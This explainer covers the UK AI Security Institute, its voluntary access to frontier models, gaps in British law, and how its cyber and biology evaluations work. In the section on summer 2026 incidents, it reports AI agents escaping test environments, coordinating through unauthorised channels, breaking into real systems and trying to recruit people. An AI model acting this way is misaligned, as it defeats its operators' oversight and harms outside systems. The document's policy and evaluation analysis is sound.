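# UK oversight of frontier AI and the capacity of the AI Security Institute

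## What is the AI Security Institute, and why does the UK rely on it?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them, and share their findings with ministers, allied governments and the companies that built the models. Parliament has passed no law written for such models, so the government relies on the institute to find out what they can do. The institute depends on companies to give it access to their models. It cannot make a company hand over a model or stop a company from releasing one.

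In September 2026 the companies temporarily withdrew their consent to testing. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, but dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In November a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in the British system. Both the withdrawal and the gaps stem from choices ministers made in 2023.

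### Testing without enforcing

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as newer ones overtake older ones. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Officials have never defined the term precisely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, called it "contested" and extended the institute's scope to systems designed for one specific task, where these could do serious harm.

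An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring. A tester might set a model a hacking task to see how far it gets, or try to trick it into explaining how to make a weapon. Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to run such tests before the model's public release, when the company can still repair a weak filter or hold the model back. After release, testers learn about a danger at the same time as the people who might exploit it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can download its trained parameters.

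A regulator is a public body that can set or enforce binding rules, normally using statutory powers, which come from an Act of Parliament. For example, a drug company cannot lawfully put a new medicine on the British market until the medicines regulator has studied the test results and licensed it. AISI has no equivalent power. The UK government wrote in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its evaluations have no pass mark. When its testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and ministers, but the company decides whether to release the model.

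The government created a testing body without also writing rules, mostly because officials in 2023 did not think they knew enough to write them. Companies were doing most of the testing of advanced systems themselves, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also bear on national security and need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The government therefore chose to build up its own understanding first and use it to shape regulation later.

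Ministers designed the institute as a first step, but the regulation has not followed. A later government promised an AI bill. Press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggested that it would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and set AISI at arm's length from ministers, but no such Act exists. The UK now relies on the institute for most of its oversight of frontier AI.

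### From taskforce to institute, and from safety to security

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce did safety research but also looked for uses of AI in public services and worked on strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. In November 2023 ministers turned its research team into a permanent institute and left the other work with its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies met on 1 and 2 November.

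Ministers gave it three functions: to run evaluations, to do basic research on AI safety, and to move information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Its early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- help that a model might give to criminals, hackers or weapon-makers;
- harm to society, including bias, discrimination, psychological damage and effects on democracy;
- weaknesses in a system's safeguards and security;
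- loss of control, where a system deceives its operators, copies itself or adapts to human attempts to intervene.

In February 2025 the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. He said its work centred on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department handled elsewhere. He also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and said that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed.

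Kyle's "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which lists bias and discrimination among the things to evaluate. The remit did narrow. Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's director later that year, described a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

After its focus narrowed, the AI Security Institute still listed research on the danger that people lose control of powerful systems. In mid-2026 its research areas included alignment (whether systems reliably behave as their makers intend) and control (how to oversee them if they do not). Kyle's own statement had also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. If "safety" means loss of control, the headline of a news report from the time, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), overstates the change.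 The institute also listed work on AI's influence over people's views, so it had not entirely dropped the study of social effects.

The meaning of "security" had also changed. In 2023 officials defined AI security as the protection of AI systems from attack and theft. In the institute's new name, it means protecting the country and its citizens from threats that AI systems may pose.

### What the companies agreed to

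The institute's access to models depends on a series of promises, each worded more loosely than the publicity around it. Before the Bletchley summit, leading AI companies pledged "priority access" to the taskforce. In the founding paper, the government said only that it intended to seek the same for the institute.

At the summit, governments and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI endorsed a statement on testing, which the UK government (2023) announced as a "ground-breaking plan". The statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records that participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and agreed that testing should happen before and after release. No company committed to giving a specific model to a specific tester by a set date.

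The statement also made each government responsible for ensuring that models "developed within their countries" underwent outside evaluations. A separate sentence preserved the right of other governments to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory. People in Britain mostly use models from American companies, so Britain has to base its case for overseeing them largely on that second provision.

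Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Sixteen companies made the next round of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More joined later, according to the landing page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These commitments are more substantial than the Bletchley statement. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and explain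 how it would keep risks below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The companies committed to much less on outside testing. They agreed that their risk assessments "should consider" the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". The possible evaluators were independent third parties, the companies' "home governments" (those of the countries where they have their headquarters), and other bodies those governments consider suitable. None of the original sixteen companies has its headquarters in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory was its Californian parent, Google. The Seoul text therefore gives the institute no standing of its own with any of them. It can take part as a third party invited by a company, or as a body that a foreign government considers suitable. The most important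 of those governments stopped considering it suitable in September 2026.

Since then ministers have tried to firm things up company by company, through memoranda of understanding, which are signed statements of shared intent. Most of the text in them concerns economic growth and the use of AI in public services. The parts about the institute vary:

- In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February, the two sides say they will continue their joint research on capabilities and security risks. They do not mention access before release.
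- The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in June. Cohere is a Canadian developer. Beaumont counts this agreement among those that include a commitment to work with the institute.
- In July came the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), under which cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute.
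- The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from December, goes furthest. Google DeepMind agrees to provide "priority technical access to its frontier models", and the agreement runs for 36 months. Even here the text does not specify that access comes before release.

The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind memoranda all contain the phrase "voluntary, not legally binding", so any of the three companies could stop cooperating at any time without breaking a contract. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement between the institute and Google DeepMind, which covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

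The voluntary system has still produced a lot of testing. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to Beaumont, its director at the time. He attributed the companies' willingness to the quality of the institute's work. As director he had an interest in saying so, but the companies do benefit from the testing. When the institute's staff attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, they found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. A company would much rather hear about those from a friendly government team than from an attacker. However, Beaumont's total does not separate models tested before release from those tested after it, and a company is least interested in free expert help when it expects the findings to delay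 a launch.

### Who runs it, and where it sits

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the institute's directors. De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-time government adviser who helped set up the institute, took over in August 2026, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He replaced Beaumont, an interim director who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Beaumont had succeeded the founding director, Oliver Ilott, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

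Burnikell was head of safety in the original taskforce and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to his official UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. It lists him as chief strategy officer, the post he took in August. By 30 November, when the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), it was calling both men directors.

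The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its vice-chair is Jade Leung, who until the end of September 2026 was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up those full-time jobs for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In mid-2026 the institute listed its chair as Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who has held the post since the institute was founded. Leung once led the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior staff have worked there or at Google DeepMind. Their experience helps the institute understand the companies it tests, but it also raises a fair question about independence.

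The institute moved within government in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other ministries. Responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, as set out in the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. In a press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the government named the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet instead. The two descriptions are compatible, since the new office combines No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. The government's website now lists the AI Security Institute as "part of the Cabinet Office", but at the end of November the institute's own page footers still named DSIT.

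So the institute is now closer to the prime minister. It also shares an office with a new AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 one, which aims to drive growth and spread AI through public services. Leung advises that taskforce on security alongside her role at the institute. None of this changed what the institute can demand of a company. Because no Act of Parliament created the institute, a prime minister can quickly move it between departments, but only Parliament can give it statutory powers.

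MPs scrutinise arrangements like this through select committees, cross-party groups that each examine a government department. A committee can question ministers, officials and company executives, publish its findings and recommend changes, and the government is expected to reply. It cannot change the law, order a minister to act or make a company open a model to testers. The ten gaps of November 2026 came from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the BIST Committee), chaired by Liam Byrne. Its name matches that of the ministry that took over science policy from DSIT, but the institute moved to the Cabinet Office.

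## What does British law require of companies that build frontier AI?

No British law requires a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, show it to the government, or withhold it if the tests go badly. Companies must still obey laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes, such as those on personal data, online content and defective goods. Some of these laws carry heavy fines, and a few apply to AI more broadly than one might expect.

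### The 2023 choice to have no AI law

In March 2023, seven months before founding the institute, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper (a formal statement of policy) titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against both a new AI law and a new AI regulator. They asked existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data, Ofcom for online services, and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance. Each regulator would apply five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The principles had no legal force, though ministers thought they might later require regulators to take account of them.

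Ministers reasoned that the risks of AI depend on its use, so existing regulators are best placed to oversee it in their own fields. On this view, software that sorts holiday photographs needs little oversight, while similar software in a cancer scanner needs a lot, and should get it from the people who already regulate scanners. This approach works tolerably well for a product with one use, but badly for a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and fraudsters might all use. Because each regulator covers only the uses in its own field, none is responsible for the model itself.

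Ministers accepted some of this in February 2024, when they said in response to comments on the white paper that the most capable general-purpose systems would probably need binding rules eventually, but not yet.

### What existing laws reach

Data protection law comes closest to regulating how companies train models. The UK GDPR, the version of the EU's GDPR that Britain kept after Brexit, applies whenever a company handles information about identifiable people, and text scraped from the web contains a lot of it. A developer needs a lawful basis for using such data and must assess high-risk uses before they begin. The law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain, and the Information Commissioner's Office can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the law is meant to protect the people whose data is used, so a model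 that gave expert help with making a nerve agent could still comply with it fully.

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, requires online services to manage the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. Parliament designed it mainly for social media and search engines. It covers a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share its output with each other on the service, but a private conversation between one person and one model may fall outside it. MPs pressed the government on this, and one said in a speech republished by Parallel Parliament that ministers had commissioned work on possible loopholes. In February 2026, Keir Starmer's government promised to put all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties concern what a chatbot shows its users and do not require a company to find out whether its model can, for example, hack a power station.

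Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, people injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind, and it is doubtful whether it covers a model used over the internet. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the rules. In the October 2026 Budget, the government said it would build on that review and consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin noted in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (2026) that the pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and that it is unclear whether ministers have in mind a right to sue, duties on software companies, or both.

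Medical devices are an exception, because the law can require checks before a product goes on sale. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a company selling a chatbot to diagnose cancer would have to show that it works. A company selling a general-purpose model states no such purpose, so the requirement does not apply, even if millions of people ask the model about possible cancer symptoms.

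Cyber law mostly puts duties on the organisations that attackers target. The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health and water, and some digital businesses, such as cloud providers, to secure their networks and report serious incidents. A hospital trust may therefore have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the company that built the agent has no such duty unless it also runs a service the regulations cover. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to attackers, but it makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime only if a person intended the access and knew they had no authority for it. Prosecutors would struggle to prove this against a company whose agent did something nobody there had planned.

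British law has rules on the personal data that goes into a model, the content that comes out, and the networks that someone might attack with it. Almost no rules apply when a company discovers what its new model can do, uses it internally and decides whether to release it. Ministers can block the sale of a British AI company under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but they have no comparable power to block the release of a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that listed the ten gaps, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that any action will follow when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

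### The bill that never came

Labour promised to fill much of this gap. Its manifesto for the 2024 general election pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This narrow pledge would not have covered the start-ups and ordinary businesses that use AI, which make up most of the industry that ministers wanted to grow.

Labour won, and in July 2024 the new government set out its plans for the parliamentary session in the King's Speech. It committed to seeking "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but the wording was weaker than the manifesto's, and its list of planned bills did not include one on AI. The list did include a cyber security bill, and the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025) set out that bill's planned measures the following spring. The government later introduced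 the cyber security bill in Parliament but never introduced an AI bill.

In late 2024 ministers were still talking about legislating within a year. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had put the bill off, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, now wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. That tied a measure aimed at a handful of companies to a bitter dispute between AI developers and the creative industries.

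Starmer's government also worked on making pre-release testing compulsory, but the Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that this work had lapsed. By then Andy Burnham was prime minister, and events had made the question of compulsory testing much more urgent.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a long task using software tools and making its own decisions. These agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

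Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), put four questions to him about the break-in:

- What did the government think it implied for the UK's AI safety framework?
- What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and did he consider them adequate?
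- What had the government discussed with developers about systems that bypass their controls, and how confident was it in the companies' own testing before release?
- Were voluntary commitments still sufficient, or was the government considering statutory requirements?

She asked for a reply by 18 September. Three days after she wrote, Narayan gave Parliament a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), which addressed some of the same issues. He confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported incidents over the summer. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels their operators had not intended. Some agents reached real systems outside the test, and some tried to get real people to do things for them.

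Narayan also asked Parliament to see the incidents in context, saying that all had happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. In some cases staff had misconfigured the environment or set the agent an impossible task. Some agents had been told that they were in a simulation and still believed this after reaching the real internet. In its own case, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and was now tightening its controls. Narayan said existing good practice "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

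He meant this as reassurance, but it could equally support the case for legislation. If ordinary good practice would have stopped the agents, then some of the world's best-funded companies were not following it, and neither was the government's own testing body. Narayan added that the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards in their own countries. Raising standards for potential victims will therefore give only limited protection if the people running the agents are careless.

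Narayan mainly offered funding and guidance as remedies. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a team that could respond to incidents involving agents. He said he would consider whether to strengthen protections against autonomous systems through existing cyber guidance and a forthcoming statutory code of practice. On Onwurah's second and fourth questions, he described no duty on developers to report incidents and did not say whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

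More incidents followed, and by early October agents from American companies had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had also resigned publicly, accusing AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Pressure for a law grew, and Narayan responded to it in a surprising way at the Labour Party conference in late September.

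### Does copyright law already ban frontier AI?

Narayan told the conference that Britain had, in effect, already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. His reasons were that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture". The transformer is the design behind nearly all of today's language models. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

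The first reason is a shortage, not a legal prohibition, and ministers are trying to attract more data centres.

The second reason is partly true. To train a model, a developer copies enormous amounts of text, and in Britain copying a protected work generally requires the owner's permission. The law has an exception for computer analysis of texts, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trained a commercial model in Britain on books and articles it had no licence for would probably infringe copyright on a huge scale.

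But that falls far short of a ban. John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training is lawful if the developer owns the material or has a licence for it. Getting rights to datasets of that size is difficult and expensive, but a rich enough company can pay. Infringement is also unlikely to be a crime. Copyright owners usually enforce their rights by suing, so a developer who trains a model without permission risks damages and perhaps a court order, if the owners find out and can afford the case.

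British copyright law also doesn't cover training done abroad. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest thing to a test case, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for copying its photographs to train an image generator. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the UK, and it dropped that part of its claim. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, though Getty later won permission to appeal. Under that ruling, a developer can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain without infringing British copyright. Britain is mainly exposed to models trained in America and China, so a ban on training in Britain would do little for public safety even if one existed.

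More fundamentally, copyright protects authors, so a model's lawfulness under it depends on whether the developer had the right to use the training text, not on how dangerous the model is. Nor has the government treated copyright as a safety measure. From December 2024 it consulted on letting developers train on protected works unless the owners objected, an idea it later backed away from. That change would have largely removed Narayan's ban without being seen as a decision about superintelligence.

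### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In the autumn the government turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had introduced in the Commons in November 2025 and which was in the House of Lords by October 2026. The bill updates the NIS Regulations. A minister's speech to the Lords, published on Westminster Brief, lists the main additions: data centres above a certain size, companies that manage other organisations' IT systems, and "large load controllers", which control the flow of electricity to large numbers of smart appliances. Regulators will also be able to designate critical suppliers to essential services. *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the new duties apply to businesses that provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established.

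The bill's new categories do not include AI developers. A developer might come under the bill because it runs a large data centre in Britain, but its duties would cover the security of the building and its networks, not what its models can do.

Some parliamentarians tried to add to these requirements. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a clause giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency (*Alex Sobel's amendment*, hosted by the campaign group ControlAI). Peers made a similar demand in September, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Such powers would work best on computers in Britain and could not be used to turn off a model running in Texas, for example.

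On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyber-attacks and loss of control. He mentioned ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI risks that spread across organisations, and investigate incidents so that others could learn from them. This was the closest he had come to answering Onwurah's question about reporting.

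A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it modestly as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would reach much further, giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models, and punish those that refused. In her reading, it would do this through the bill's rules on critical suppliers, so a developer could come within scope if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith, a critic of the clause, also objected that ministers had added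 it at the last substantive stage for amendments, with a debate due on 26 October and little other chance for scrutiny.

Both accounts may be accurate. Ministers often take wide powers in an Act and then use them narrowly, and the reach of these powers will depend largely on rules that ministers have yet to write. Even on Smith's reading, the clause seems unlikely to secure a test of a model that nobody outside the company has used yet, because a developer becomes a supplier when an essential service uses its model, which normally happens after release. In November, weeks after ministers tabled the amendment, the BIST Committee still listed access to models, incident reporting and the power to halt a deployment among the gaps in British law, and it called for new legislation.

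### What ministers now say about legislating

At the party conference, Narayan said he would not legislate for its own sake, though he also called testing "good but clearly insufficient", as Ahmed reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (2026). Two weeks later, in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but said it would not rely on law alone.

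These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a minister can oppose pointless bills and support necessary ones. But Narayan has not said what would make a law on frontier AI necessary, and the summer's break-ins evidently did not convince him that one was needed. His priorities help explain why he chose the cyber bill. He told reporters at the conference that he was much more focused on the general rise in cyber risk than on human extinction, which he thought would take a long chain of unlikely steps.

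In the Imperial speech he compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them, and he took this to show that institutions with real expertise matter as much as new laws. The example is good, but it fits the AI Security Institute awkwardly, because the 1833 Act also gave the inspectors the right to enter mills, while the institute has expertise but no right of entry.

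By December the government's position had hardened. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that he rejected calls for a law on frontier AI, and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He thought that no country could pass such a law alone, and feared that if Britain tried, it might lose access to the best models and be left with rules and nobody to apply them to (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also worried that a new regulator could lead the institute to lose its early access to American systems.

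Britain can legally regulate foreign AI companies on its own, despite the claim that one country cannot. It already applies its data protection law to foreign companies that serve British users, and the government's cyber bill does much the same for foreign suppliers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee, responded that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's practical worry is more convincing, since a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell.

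Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the European Union, which regulates such models. The gap of four percentage points suggests that regulation may make companies somewhat more likely to hold models back, but the 7% shows that they sometimes do so even in a country with no frontier AI law. These figures cover releases to customers, not the institute's early access, which companies grant voluntarily and can withdraw more easily. They withdrew it in September 2026, at Washington's request, when Britain had no frontier AI law and no bill to create one.

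## How does the institute test a model, and what can its tests show?

When a company gives the institute a model, the testers mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a virus. They can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, or that it will behave the same way outside the test.

### One test from start to finish

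In April 2026 the institute tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, could hack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the tests.

The researchers began with the risk that an attacker could have a model attack a poorly defended network on its own. They then needed tasks that would show whether a model could do this. The simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which testers hide a short string of text (the flag) in a computer system and the model has to exploit a weakness to find it. These are easy to score because the model either produces the right string or doesn't. But each one tests a single skill, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

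The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one called The Last Ones, the model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, a task the institute thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Such tests are slow to build. The institute estimated that its early test suites took thousands of hours of work.

The institute normally reaches a model through an API, a connection that lets its software send the model instructions and receive its output. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, explains that testers get a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. For hacking tests, the developer often switches safeguards off so that testers can measure what the model can do without refusals affecting the results.

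A language model by itself only produces text. To let it hack, the testers add a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and lets it try again. They also cap the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The cap on The Last Ones was 100 million tokens per attempt.

A model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so the testers repeat the task. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step task, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

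With a larger set of tasks, the institute calculates a success rate for each task (three successes in ten attempts gives 0.3) and averages the rates. Its margin of error is the standard deviation of those rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. This measures how much the average might change if the testers had picked other tasks of the same kind, but not whether such tasks resemble real attacks.

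The institute mostly uses other language models to judge written answers. For example, a judge model marks a laboratory protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment) out of ten, and a mark below five means that something essential is missing. The institute then tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check whether the marks were meaningful.

To interpret a model's score, the institute also compares it with human performance. In biology and chemistry, it gave the same questions to people with PhDs or similar experience. In hacking, it timed human experts on just over a third of its single-skill tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, have the fewest human timings.

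Finally, the institute reports its findings to the companies, national security bodies and foreign counterparts, and they also inform policy, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The public sees only some of the findings. The institute keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret, partly to prevent misuse and partly, as the trade body techUK (2024) noted, to stop anyone from gaming them. Both reasons are good, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the tests that matter most.

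### Inspect, the software behind the tests

The institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, software it wrote and made free for anyone to use in 2024. Inspect gives a model its instructions and tools, runs an exchange with it over many turns, and passes the result to a scorer, which can be another model. Without Inspect, each team of testers would have to write its own version, and small differences between versions could change the scores.

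The institute has since added to Inspect, according to summaries on AISI's blog. Inspect Evals is a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. A sandboxing toolkit keeps agents inside sealed environments, and Inspect Scout helps testers search the long records that agents leave. METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, three outside research groups that test models, have all used Inspect. Outsiders can therefore check the institute's tools, but not its secret tasks.

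### Hacking

The institute's test results on hacking go out of date within months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled two years of tests on models released up to October 2025. By then the best models completed half of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone in their first few years in the job, up from under 9% in late 2023. In 2025 a model completed expert-level tasks, which usually need ten years' experience, for the first time. On a cyber range, though, models still rarely got past the easier stages.

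In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished the range The Last Ones and succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. That was the best result for about a month. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The earlier checkpoint had failed on Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. By then both models were solving almost all of the institute's longest single-skill tasks, so those tasks could no longer measure how good the models were.

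These were attacks on small networks with nobody defending them. The institute therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

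Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. The testers told the models to take over the Windows systems in the research part of the network, but gave them no information about how to do it. The models formed theories about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

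Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company's network. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Automated software guarded the machines, but no security staff were watching for intruders, and an important set of Windows protections was switched off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the model-testing security company Irregular, found that this model could not break into fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible, since "hardened" covers a wide range of defences and Zero Energy had some gaps.

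The institute also tests open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges. Neither finished the hardest range. Testing before release would be especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

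### Biology and chemistry

The main published figures here still come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They describe models more than a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do.

The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, covering topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than they did, a score of roughly 61%. On questions about why an experiment has gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

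A model that can answer questions may not help someone make a weapon, so the institute also ran a study with people. It asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus in a laboratory. Some could use frontier models and the others had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with a model would have.

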